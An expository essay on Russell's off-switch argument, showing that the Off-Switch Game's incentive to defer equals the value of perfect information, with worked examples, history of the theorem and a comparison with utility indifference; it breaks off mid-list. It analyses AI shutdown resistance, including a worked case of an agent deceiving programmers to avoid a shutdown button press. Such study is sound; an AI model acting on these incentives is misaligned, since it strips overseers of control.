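# Uncertain Objectives, Deference and the Value of Information: What the Off-Switch Results Add to Decision Analysis

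## Russell's proposal and the value-of-information theorem

In decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, the value of information is how much better a decision maker expects to do if she sees a piece of evidence before choosing. Between the 1920s and the 1960s, several people independently proved that free information never has negative value. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made a similar argument about artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences, but does not know exactly what they are, will let people correct it and switch it off because their corrections give it information it needs.

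Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), including Russell, formalize the argument in *The Off-Switch Game*. They call their reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information", which raises the question of how much their argument adds to a theorem that decision analysts already had.

### Russell's three principles

Russell set out his proposal for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019) and restated it in an essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He argues against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers choose an objective, such as a cost to minimise or a reward to maximise, and the machine finds the actions that it expects to achieve it. Control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way. Russell thinks the model fails outside the laboratory because people can almost never write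 down what they want completely and correctly. Chess is an exception, since its rules define winning. Designers of the algorithms that select social media posts typically set them to maximise clicks or something close to clicks, and Russell holds that these algorithms learn to manipulate users into clicking more predictably.

In a passage of his book quoted in a review by AI and Faith, Russell allows that the standard model works if the objective is complete and correct or if people can easily reset the machine, but he expects neither condition to hold as AI grows more powerful. He doubts the second because a machine with a fixed objective has a motive to prevent its own shutdown, even without a survival instinct. Being switched off would stop it from achieving its objective, or in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Steve Omohundro had made the general point in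 2008, when he described self-preservation as a subgoal that helps with almost any other goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that others disagree and think a machine would resist shutdown only if someone programmed it to.

Russell's alternative consists of three principles, which he addresses to the people who build machines and does not intend as lines of code:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
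2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell defends the first by saying that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not. The second follows from the difficulty of writing preferences down. If someone specified them completely, the uncertainty would vanish and the standard model would return as a special case. He finds it odd that AI researchers accepted uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of actions in the 1980s, yet mostly kept treating the objective as known. A program that recommends medical treatment, for instance, starts without information about what a particular patient, the patient's relatives and the insurer want.

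The third principle connects the other two to the off switch, because pressing a switch is human behaviour. Suppose a machine is about to act and a person can stop it. If she lets it go ahead, the action must be good for her, and the machine gets to carry it out. If she stops it, the action must be bad for her, and the machine has avoided doing harm. Both outcomes serve her preferences, so a machine whose only aim is to satisfy them has no reason to disable the switch and usually has some reason to keep it working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this holds even when the machine is highly confident that the action is good. They also note that it depends on the machine being uncertain about what she wants and on her choosing effectively according to her own preferences.

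Russell attaches great weight to the result. In *Human Compatible*, he calls the off-switch problem "really the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems" (quoted in Neth (2025), *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, which is critical of the argument). The essay claims that an uncertain machine has a "non-negative incentive" to let people switch it off, and also makes the stronger claim that the machine will, in general, defer to human control. The stronger claim needs more support, because a non-negative incentive can be zero, which would leave the machine indifferent.

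### Expected utility and unknown payoffs

Both the theorem and Russell's argument use expected utility, the usual measure of how good a choice is when its outcome is uncertain. Utility is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an action, she takes its utility in each possible state of the world, multiplies by the probability she gives that state, and adds up the results:

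$$E[U(a,\theta)] = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,U(a,\theta)$$

Here $a$ is the action and $\theta$ (theta) is whatever she does not know. Under the theory, she should pick the action with the highest total. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its standard foundation in 1954, when he proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few coherence conditions chooses as though she were maximising expected utility, with some set of probabilities and some utility scale (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

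Drilling a well is an example with no human preferences to discover. A driller can leave a piece of ground alone and receive 0, or drill and receive the well's payoff after costs. She considers every payoff between −40 and 60 equally likely. For simplicity, a unit of payoff counts as a unit of utility. Drilling has an expected value of 10, so she drills. The numbers come from Russell's *Human Compatible*, where, as Neth reports, they describe how much a woman might like a hotel that her software assistant could book for her.

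The same arithmetic shows why a fixed objective gives a machine an incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose a machine assigns a value of 1 to delivering a cup of coffee and 0 to anything else, and estimates a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.95. Disabling it, if that carries no penalty, has an expected value of 1. The calculation leaves out the person's reason for pressing the switch, so it treats a deliberate press the same as a power cut.

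Making the machine unsure of its objective does not change this by itself. The driller doesn't know what her well pays, but as long as she cannot find out more, she behaves exactly like a driller who knows that her well pays 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the general fact as well known for Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent that moves through a series of states, chooses an action in each and collects rewards as it goes. Let $r_\theta$ be the reward function if $\theta$ is the truth, and let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Averaged over the agent's uncertainty, the policy is worth

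$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] = E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \bar r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad \bar r = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,r_\theta .$$

The two sides differ only in the order of the sums. The right side uses a single reward function $\bar r$, the average of all the candidates, so the best policy for the uncertain agent is also the best policy for an agent that is certain of $\bar r$. A designer could therefore make a machine uncertain about human preferences without changing its behaviour, including its response to the off switch.

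The rearrangement is valid only if nothing the agent observes depends on $\theta$. If something does, the agent can base its actions on that observation, the policy no longer has the same expected path under every $\theta$, and the average reward function gives the wrong answer. Russell uses this condition to separate the old model from the new one. Uncertainty about objectives doesn't affect the decision unless more evidence about them may arrive, and in his model people's behavior provides that evidence while the machine is running. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the corresponding point about the switch. A machine that does not treat a press as evidence against its own estimate of utility is likely to have a reason either to protect itself or to switch itself off.

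The argument depends on both uncertainty and a chance to reduce it. The value-of-information theorem gives a general account of what that chance is worth.

### The theorem

Suppose that the chooser can see a piece of evidence $e$ before she acts. She starts with prior probabilities, and after seeing $e$ she moves to posterior probabilities, which are her prior probabilities conditional on $e$. If she chooses straight away, the best she can expect is

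$$V_0 = \max_a E[U(a,\theta)].$$

If she waits, she will pick whichever action is best by her posterior. She does not yet know which evidence will turn up, so she has to average over the possibilities:

$$V_1 = E_e\Big[\max_a E[U(a,\theta)\mid e]\Big].$$

The value of the information is $V_1 - V_0$, and by the theorem it is never negative.

The proof takes three steps. Let $a^*$ be the action that looks best now. Whatever evidence arrives, the best action in the light of it is at least as good, in the light of it, as $a^*$:

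$$\max_a E[U(a,\theta)\mid e] \;\ge\; E[U(a^*,\theta)\mid e].$$

We now average both sides over all the evidence that might arrive, weighting each piece by its probability. The left side becomes $V_1$. The right side becomes the expected utility of $a^*$, which is $V_0$, because the average of an action's conditional expectations is its unconditional expectation. Hence $V_1 \ge V_0$, meaning that the expected maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations. Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two formulas differ only in whether one adds up or maximises first, and that someone who can choose afresh for each result cannot do worse than someone who must make one choice for all of them.

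The two sides are equal if $a^*$ remains a best action whatever the evidence turns out to be, and they differ if the chooser gives positive probability to evidence that would make $a^*$ inferior. Information therefore has value for this decision only if it could change what she does, no matter how much she learns from it.

Savage's sure-thing principle gives a more intuitive argument for the theorem. Under this principle, anyone who would prefer an option if some proposition were true, and would also prefer it if the proposition were false, should prefer it without knowing which. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, applies the principle to learning. Once the chooser has learned something, she will judge her new choice at least as good as the one she would have made in ignorance. She can foresee this whatever she learns, so she should prefer to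 learn.

### The well with a survey

Suppose the driller is now offered a survey that reveals the payoff exactly. With probability 0.6 the payoff is positive, and she drills and receives 30 on average. With probability 0.4 it is negative, and she does not drill and receives 0. Her expected payoff is 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for drilling without the survey, so the survey is worth 8. This equals the expected loss she avoids, 0.4 × 20 = 8, because losing wells occur 40 per cent of the time and lose 20 on average.

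This figure is the value of perfect information, and no survey of any kind can be worth more to her. Cruder surveys are worth less, and some are worth nothing:

| What the driller learns before choosing | What she then does | Expected result | Worth of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Drills | 10 | – |
| The exact payoff | Drills if it is positive | 18 | 8 |
| Whether the payoff is above 20 | Drills only if it is | 16 | 6 |
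| Whether the payoff is above 50 | Drills either way | 10 | 0 |

The last row shows a survey that cannot change her choice. If the payoff is not above 50, it still averages 5, which is better than leaving the ground alone. So she drills whatever the result, even though she learns something about the ground from it.

The third row illustrates Pettigrew's warning that true evidence can mislead. Suppose that the well would pay 10. The survey correctly reports that the payoff is not above 20. Given that report, the payoff averages −10, so the driller abandons a profitable well, and she would have done better to ignore the survey. The theorem allows this, because it concerns the average payoff, taken beforehand, over everything the survey might report. Here, abandoning the wells that would pay between 0 and 20 costs her 2 in expectation, abandoning the losing wells saves her 8, and the difference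 is the 6 in the table.

When the range of possible payoffs stays 100 wide, the survey's value also depends on how close the decision is to begin with. If payoffs run from −20 to 80, a perfect survey is worth only 2. If they run from 0 to 100, it is worth nothing, because no result could stop her drilling. It is worth the most, 12.5, when they run from −50 to 50 and drilling and not drilling look equally good. The value of information therefore depends on how much her uncertainty bears on the choice, as well as on how uncertain she is.

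Without a survey, a driller who is certain that the well pays 10 acts like the uncertain driller in the previous section. If they are offered a survey, the certain driller will pay nothing for it, while the uncertain driller should pay up to 8. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, the literature defines the value of information as the expected gain in money when the chooser is risk-neutral, and otherwise as either the gain in expected utility or the most she should pay. All these definitions give the same number for the well.

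### Who proved it

As far as historians know, Frank Ramsey, who died in January 1930, was the first to have the result. His two-page sketch was published only in 1990, as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). Ramsey let $\phi(p)$ be the best a chooser can expect when she gives probability $p$ to some unknown proposition, and he showed that the curve of $\phi$ bends upwards everywhere. Evidence will move her from $p$ to one of two new probabilities, one higher and one lower, whose expected value is still $p$. A straight line between two points on an upward-bending curve runs above the curve, and the gap at $p$ is her expected gain. In Ramsey's version the gain is strictly positive whenever the evidence is relevant, because his chooser adjusts continuous quantities and any shift in probability changes her best setting a little. The driller has only two actions, so a relevant survey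 can leave her choice unchanged.

Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who spent the academic year 1929–30 at Cambridge, published a version of the value-of-information theorem in the journal *Mind* in 1931. She compared a gambler who faces a series of bets knowing only a general description of each event with one who knows something more specific. Torsell explains the set-up with coins drawn from a bag, where red coins land heads 80 per cent of the time and blue coins 30 per cent. A gambler who sees the colour before each toss can match her bet to the coin, so her total expected gain cannot be lower than if she had not seen it. Hosiasson's proof covers only this kind of repeated bet, and philosophers overlooked it for decades. Pettigrew credits her with the first published definition of what evidence is worth to a decision maker. He considers the definition a more important contribution than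 the theorem, and the shortness of the proof supports his view.

Savage included a proof of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated the value of sample information in their 1961 textbook on applied decision theory, and Ronald Howard brought the value of information into decision analysis in 1966. The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in a three-page note of 1967, which answered a philosophical question A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Ayer had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence if the probability based on less evidence is an equally correct statement of what that evidence supports. Good answered that she can expect to do better by using more evidence. He made no great claim to originality and cited earlier partial versions.

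In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), David Blackwell asked when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision maker, whatever her probabilities and preferences. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, this is so exactly when someone could produce the second source's signal from the first's by adding random noise. The older value-of-information theorem follows, because adding enough noise to any survey makes it useless, so every survey is at least as good as none. Economists rely on Blackwell's work more than philosophers do, and some are still extending it, including Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022) in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems*.

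### What the proof relies on

Skyrms and Pettigrew list the conditions under which the proof works. Gathering the evidence must cost nothing and must not alter the state of the world or the payoffs. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is dry. The chooser must also have the same options after gathering the evidence as before, and must be able to take whichever then looks best.

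Other conditions concern the chooser. She maximises expected utility in Savage's version of the theory, where her action does not affect the probabilities of the states. She has one precise probability for each state. She updates by conditioning, so her new probability for a hypothesis is her old probability for it given the evidence. Skyrms adds that she must be certain in advance that she will update this way and act on the result. The evidence must be true, and the possible findings must form a partition, so that exactly one of them turns up in any state of the world.

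All the expectations use the chooser's own prior. A driller who wrongly believes that payoffs run from 0 to 100 will value a survey at nothing, and she satisfies all of these conditions even if her well will lose 30.

### Three questions about novelty

The theorem Russell uses is old. Ramsey had it before 1930, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues invoke it as an established result. Its application to human preferences may be new. Russell puts a person's preferences in the place of the payoff underground and her behaviour in the place of the survey, but someone may have done this before him, perhaps for a purpose other than keeping machines under control.

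The remaining question is whether the off switch has effects that the theorem does not cover. A driller who orders a survey learns about the ground and still makes the decision, whereas a machine that defers to a person with an off switch leaves the decision to her. She may decide badly, have information that the machine lacks, or answer differently because of how the machine presents the question. Neth agrees that deferring to her resembles learning before choosing, but he considers the analogy imperfect.

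## The off-switch game calculated as a value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed their game to measure how much reason a machine has not to disable its off switch. It has two players, a human H and a machine R (a "robot" in their paper), and one action, a, that R could take. R wants whatever is best for H but does not know how much the action would help or harm her. H chooses according to her preferences, which she cannot simply write down for R in advance.

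### The rules

R moves first and has three options:

- a: act at once without consulting H. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- w(a): tell H that it proposes to do a, and wait for her response.
- s: switch itself off.

If R waits, H either presses the off switch or lets a go ahead. Let $U$ be the utility of a to H. The authors give switching off a utility of 0, which costs them no generality because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. So $U$ measures how much better or worse a is for H than a machine that is off. Both players receive the same payoff, and H's choice affects it only if R waits:

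| R's move | H presses the switch | H does not press it |
|---|---|---|
| w(a): propose and wait | 0 | $U$ |
| a: act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| s: switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The machine gets to choose whether H can stop it. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Hadfield-Menell explains that the game is meant to reveal a machine's incentive to bypass oversight, so the machine needs an option to bypass it.

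Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that H lets the action go ahead when its utility to her is $U$. Deferring is then worth $E[\pi(U)\,U]$ to R. The incentive to defer, $\Delta$ (delta), is this amount minus the value of the better of R's other two moves:

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\,0).$$

A rational human lets a go ahead if $U$ is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Deferring to her therefore yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so

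$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],\,0).$$

Both expectations use R's own beliefs about $U$.

### Theorem 1

By Theorem 1, the main result for rational humans, $\Delta$ is never negative, so R never loses by deferring. If R gives positive probability both to $U > 0$ and to $U < 0$, then $\Delta$ is positive and deferring is R's only best move.

The proof compares deferring with each alternative separately. Switching off yields 0, so the advantage of deferring over switching off is $E[\max(U,0)]$. Acting at once yields $U$, and $\max(U,0) - U = \max(-U,0)$, so the advantage of deferring over acting is $E[\max(-U,0)]$. The incentive to defer is the smaller of these two advantages:

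$$\Delta = \min\big\{E[\max(U,0)],\; E[\max(-U,0)]\big\}.$$

Both are averages of quantities that are never negative, which proves the first part. The first average is positive if R gives any probability to $U > 0$, and the second if R gives any probability to $U < 0$. If both hold, the smaller average is positive, which proves the second part.

The machine is dangerous if it acts at once and useless if it switches itself off. In his talk slides, *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell treats the advantages of deferring over these two moves as separate requirements. The machine should be corrigible, meaning that it does not resist correction or shutdown, and functional, meaning that it does not shut itself down for no reason. Theorem 1 shows that an uncertain machine facing a rational human meets both requirements.

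$\Delta$ has the same formula as the value of information, $V_1 - V_0$. R's best choice without evidence is worth $V_0 = \max(E[U],0)$. If R could learn $U$ before choosing between acting and switching off, its expected payoff would be $V_1 = E[\max(U,0)]$. The first part of Theorem 1 is therefore the theorem $V_1 \ge V_0$ applied to these two options.

The second part of Theorem 1 corresponds to the condition that information has value only if it could change the choice. Without evidence, R prefers to act if $E[U]$ is positive and to switch off if it is negative. H's answer can change that choice only if R thinks it possible that $U$ has the opposite sign.

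### The hotel and the well

The driller's numbers came from Russell's hotel example. As Neth retells it, a software assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice, and considers every utility for her between −40 and 60 equally likely. The two problems correspond line by line:

| The well | The hotel |
|---|---|
| The driller | Rob |
| The payoff of the well | Alice's utility from the hotel, $U$ |
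| Drill, or leave the ground alone | Book, or do nothing |
| A perfect survey | Alice's yes or no |
| Drilling without a survey: 10 | Booking without asking: 10 |
| Drilling only if the payoff is positive: 0.6 × 30 = 18 | Booking only if Alice agrees: 0.6 × 30 = 18 |
| Value of the survey: 8 | Incentive to defer, $\Delta$: 8 |

Deferring is worth 18 more than doing nothing, which is worth 0, and 8 more than booking. These are the two averages in the proof of Theorem 1. The smaller one, $\Delta$, is the expected loss that Alice's refusals prevent, so Rob's incentive to defer is the value of perfect information about Alice's utility.

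### Why yes or no is enough

Alice gives Rob much less information than a perfect survey gives the driller. If she says yes, Rob learns only that $U$ is between 0 and 60. Her answer still has the same value as perfect information, because Rob can only book or do nothing. Booking is better whenever $U$ is positive and worse whenever it is negative, so knowing the exact number would not change what Rob does.

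But the answer has to divide the possibilities at the right point. The driller's survey was worth 6 to her instead of 8 when it reported only whether the payoff was above 20. A rational Alice divides the possibilities at 0 without instruction from Rob, because she prefers the hotel to no hotel only when its value to her is above 0.

With a third option, a yes or no can fall short. Suppose that Rob could also book a shorter stay, which would give Alice half the utility of the full stay plus 10 for getting home sooner. The short stay has an expected utility of 15, so without asking Rob would now book that. Each option is best for some values of $U$:

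| Alice's utility from the full stay | Best option | Probability | Average utility of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to −20 | Do nothing | 0.2 | 0 |
| −20 to 20 | Short stay | 0.4 | 10 |
| 20 to 60 | Full stay | 0.4 | 40 |

If Rob knew $U$ exactly, the expected result would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 20, so perfect information is worth 20 − 15 = 5. In the off-switch game, Rob can only propose one stay and wait for Alice to approve or stop it. Proposing the full stay is worth 18, as before. Proposing the short stay is worth 16, because Alice approves it 80 per cent of the time and it gives her 20 on average when she does. The incentive to defer is therefore 18 − 15 = 3. The other 2 is lost when $U$ lies between −20 and 20, because Alice can only approve or reject the full stay, although the short one would suit her better. If she could choose among all three options, her answer would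 also be worth 5.

Deferring still cannot hurt ($\Delta \ge 0$) with any number of actions. The machine can always propose the action that looks best to it beforehand, and a rational human will stop that action only if she is better off with the machine switched off. However, $\Delta$ may be less than the value of perfect information.

### Normally distributed beliefs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot $\Delta$ for a machine whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean $\mu$ (mu) and standard deviation $\sigma$ (sigma). The curve has an exact formula. Write $U = \mu + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $\varphi$ (phi) be the density of $Z$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that $Z$ is below $x$. Since $U$ is positive when $Z > -\mu/\sigma$, deferring to a rational human is worth

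$$E[\max(U,0)] = \int_{-\mu/\sigma}^{\infty} (\mu + \sigma z)\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma).$$

The first term on the right is $\mu$ times the probability that $U$ is positive. The second comes from the fact that the derivative of $-\varphi(z)$ is $z\varphi(z)$. To get $\Delta$, subtract $\max(\mu,0)$. If $\mu$ is positive, this means subtracting $\mu$, and $\mu\Phi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu$ equals $-\mu\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$. If $\mu$ is negative, there is nothing to subtract, and $\mu\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$ is already $-|\mu|\,\Phi(-|\mu|/\sigma)$. One formula covers both cases:

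$$\Delta = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - |\mu|\,\Phi(-|\mu|/\sigma).$$

For a machine that expects the action to be worth 10, as Rob does, the formula gives these values:

| Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Probability that the action is bad for the human | Incentive to defer, $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 15.9% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 30.9% | 3.96 |
| 40 | 40.1% | 11.45 |

Rob's uniform beliefs have a standard deviation of about 29. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives $\Delta \approx 7.2$, a little less than Rob's 8. The first row shows that the positive incentive to defer in the second part of Theorem 1 can be very small. A machine that is 97.7 per cent sure of its action gains only 0.04 by deferring on an action worth 10.

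In the plots by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, $\Delta$ rises with $\sigma$ and falls as $\mu$ moves away from 0 in either direction. Both patterns follow from the formula. $\Delta$ increases with $\sigma$ at the rate $\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$, which is always positive, and decreases with $|\mu|$ at the rate $\Phi(-|\mu|/\sigma)$. They conclude that the more uncertain the machine is about its objective, the stronger its incentive to defer.

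That conclusion does not hold for every kind of belief. A machine that considers every utility from 0 to 100 equally likely has a standard deviation of about 29, yet it gains nothing by asking, like the driller with that range of payoffs. A machine that gives a 1 per cent probability to a utility of −50 and a 99 per cent probability to a utility of about 51 has the same mean, 50, and a standard deviation of only about 10. But its incentive to defer is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, because it is unsure of the sign of $U$.

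*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that normally distributed beliefs are typically unrealistic, and uses five summary statistics to solve the game for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary human errors. When the human is rational, the two averages in the proof of Theorem 1 are enough to solve it.

Decision analysts had the normal formula by 1961. The textbook treatment of that year considers a choice between two options whose payoffs, $K_1 + k_1\omega$ and $K_2 + k_2\omega$, are straight-line functions of an unknown quantity $\omega$ (omega). In one of its examples, a factory must decide whether to accept a batch of parts or inspect every part, without knowing what fraction is defective. The two lines cross at a break-even value $\omega_b$, and the loss from choosing the wrong option grows in proportion to the distance from it. If beliefs about $\omega$ are normal,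 the value of perfect information is

$$|k_2 - k_1|\;\sigma\,L\!\left(\frac{|\mu-\omega_b|}{\sigma}\right), \qquad L(x) = \varphi(x) - x\,\Phi(-x).$$

The function $L$ is the normal loss function, which analysts used to look up in printed tables. In the off-switch game, switching off yields 0 whatever $U$ is, and acting yields $U$. The slopes therefore differ by 1, the break-even value is 0, and the 1961 formula becomes the formula for $\Delta$. Students still derive the formula in *Exercise DAVOI*, a set of course problems that uses the same integration for an investor considering a project with normally distributed profit.

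### A human compared with lightning

The authors draw a contrast between a human who presses the switch and a random event, such as lightning, that turns the machine off. To show what difference this makes, they analyse a second version of the game in which chance replaces the human. If the machine waits, the action goes ahead with probability $p$, whatever its utility, and otherwise the machine shuts down. Waiting is then worth

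$$p\,E[U] + (1-p)\times 0 = p\,E[U],$$

which can never exceed $\max(E[U],0)$. If the machine expects the action to be good, it does at least as well by acting, and if it expects the action to be bad, it does at least as well by switching itself off. Waiting ties with one of these only if $p$ is 0 or 1 or if $E[U]$ is 0.

Suppose that a random switch approves Rob's booking 60 per cent of the time. Waiting for it is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is less than the 10 Rob expects from booking outright. Alice also approves 60 per cent of the time, but deferring to her is worth 18. She approves just as often as the random switch does, so the difference of 12 comes entirely from which bookings she approves. (Statisticians would call it the covariance between her approval and $U$; the authors' Theorem 2 splits $\Delta$ in a similar way when beliefs are normal and humans make mistakes.)

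The random switch is like a survey whose result is unrelated to what is underground. The driller would pay nothing for such a survey and could ignore its result, but a machine that waits for a random switch has to accept the outcome. In Rob's case, it loses 4.

Hadfield-Menell makes the same point about design in his slides. If designers give a machine a fixed reward function and treat the human's decision as part of the environment, the value of waiting is a weighted average of the rewards for acting and shutting down. That average cannot exceed the larger of the two rewards, so the machine will prefer either to disable the switch or to turn itself off. He concludes that for almost any reward function such a machine will be "either useless or dangerous". In his interview with Filan, he says the incentive to leave the switch alone arises because the human tends to switch the machine off when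 its intended action is worse than being off.

### Making the machine indifferent

The game was partly a response to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which tried to get a machine to accept shutdown by adjusting its payoffs. In that paper's model, the agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or do not, and the agent acts again. One utility function applies if nobody presses the button, and another, which rewards shutting down, applies if somebody does. The difficulty is deciding how large that reward should be.

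Suppose that the agent's work is worth 10 to it if nobody presses the button, that shutting down after a press is worth $c$, and that the chance of a press is 50 per cent. At a cost of 1 to its work, the agent can deceive the programmers and reduce that chance to 10 per cent. It gains by doing so if

$$0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c \;>\; 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5c,$$

which is true whenever $c$ is below 7.75. At the same cost, it could alarm the programmers and raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent, which pays whenever $c$ is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove the general result: if the reward is too low, the agent will pay to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent will pay to cause one. The cheaper the manipulation, the closer $c$ has to be to 10. Their solution in this simple model is to set it equal to the utility available without a press, so that the agent has nothing to gain either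 way. The idea goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, whose example is an AI that might try to seize control of the explosives people would use to destroy it.

An indifferent agent does not resist shutdown, but it has no reason to help with it either. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to repair its shutdown button if it breaks, or at least to tell the programmers. An agent with $c = 10$ would give up nothing to do this. Hadfield-Menell's slides make the same objection. The off-switch game avoids it because the payoffs with and without a press differ, and the machine gains by keeping the switch, which the human uses to choose the higher payoff. If $\Delta$ is 8, the machine would give up as much as 8 to keep the switch working.

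The two models make different assumptions about what an agent can learn from a press. In *Corrigibility*, the probability of a press depends on what the agent does, but the agent learns nothing about its own utility function from one. Hadfield-Menell tells Filan that the paper's indifference result follows if the agent has already collected all the available information about utility, and that future systems' beliefs determine which result applies to them.

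Soares and colleagues considered uncertainty about the utility function but rejected it as a general solution. They imagine an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction and is uncertain what produces it. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. This is consistent with Theorem 1, because a press by the programmers carries no information about which drug satisfies people more or whether drugging them is satisfying. To avoid this, the designers would have to ensure that the machine is uncertain about the same quantity that guides the human's decision to press the switch, which Theorem 1 assumes.

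### Old theorem, new application

With a rational human and a single proposed action, $\Delta$ is the value of perfect information, and the two parts of Theorem 1 and the formula for normal beliefs are special cases of results that decision analysts already had. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could therefore have made a stronger claim than that their reasoning is "exactly analogous" to the value-of-information theorem.

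"The Off-Switch Game" contributes a model of the switch in which the person who presses it chooses according to the preferences that the machine is uncertain about. This gives the machine a positive reason to keep its off switch, whereas Soares and colleagues could only make the machine indifferent, and only by adjusting the payoffs. The result requires no new mathematics, and it holds only to the extent that the human's answer reveals the sign of $U$.

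## Earlier models that asked people about uncertain preferences

The proof of the value-of-information theorem holds whether the unknown quantity $\theta$ is a fact about geology or about somebody's tastes. Economists and computer scientists applied the theorem, or arguments close to it, to unknown preferences decades before the off-switch game. Their models included unknown utilities, people who supplied information about them, and software that chose between asking and acting. Most of these models did not include a person who could stop the machine or a machine that could prevent her from doing so.

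### Learning one's own tastes

The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot published a theory of adaptive utility in 1975. It describes people who do not know their own utility function and learn about it from experience, updating their probabilities as they would for any other unknown.

Suppose a diner can order a familiar dish worth 5 to her, or a new dish that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −2. The new dish averages 4, so on a single visit she should order the familiar one. If she plans to come twice, she should try the new dish first. It gives her 4 on average, and on the second visit she can order whichever dish she prefers, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 on average. Her expected total is 11.5, compared with 10 for ordering the familiar dish twice. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe early exploration of this kind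 as an investment in information.

Adaptive utility theory attracted little attention. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, reports that nobody had formally extended the value of information to the theory, and sets out to do so. His model has a single decision maker who is uncertain about her own utility and whose choices affect only herself, so it includes no second party who could answer a question or press a switch.

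### Keeping options open

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus from which a person will later pick one item. The person considers every menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Someone who already knew what she would pick could not have that strict preference, because the combined menu would be worth no more to her than whichever menu contained her favourite.

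Kreps adds one further condition: if adding some items to a menu gains her nothing, adding them to a larger version of that menu gains her nothing either. She then chooses as though the value of a menu $M$ were

$$V(M) = \sum_s \max_{x \in M} u(x,s),$$

where each $s$ is a taste she might turn out to have, and $u$ already includes the weight she gives to that taste.

Rob's hotel fits this formula. Suppose that Alice has to decide on Monday about a hotel for Friday, and that she is as unsure of her own future taste as Rob was. A booking she cannot cancel is worth 10 to her, ruling out the hotel is worth 0, and a booking she can cancel for free is worth 18. Writing $b$ for the hotel and $n$ for no hotel, the value of flexibility is

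$$V(\{b,n\}) - \max\big(V(\{b\}),\,V(\{n\})\big) = 18 - 10 = 8,$$

which is the formula for the incentive to defer, $\Delta$.

Kreps starts with someone who likes to keep her options open and shows that she acts as if she were unsure of her future tastes. But his theorem does not determine which future tastes she considers possible. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) makes the set of possible tastes essentially unique by letting her choose among a richer range of menus. It also allows her to prefer commitment in some circumstances, as a dieter might prefer a menu without cake.

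Menu models resemble the off-switch problem more closely than adaptive utility does, because the person who chooses the menu can take the final decision away from the person who chooses from it. On Monday, Alice can choose a menu with only one option, which leaves her nothing to decide on Friday. In Kreps's model the same person makes both choices, whereas economic theories of delegation assign them to two people.

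### Choosing questions by their value

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied the value of information directly to another person's preferences. Their program advises pregnant women about prenatal tests for conditions such as Down's syndrome. Both available tests raised the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one raised it more. Doctors often used one utility function for every patient, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Their model had 108 outcomes, too many to ask her about one by one.

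They treat the patient's utilities as random variables, with a prior estimated from the utilities of earlier patients. The program then repeats three steps:

1. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility under its current probabilities.
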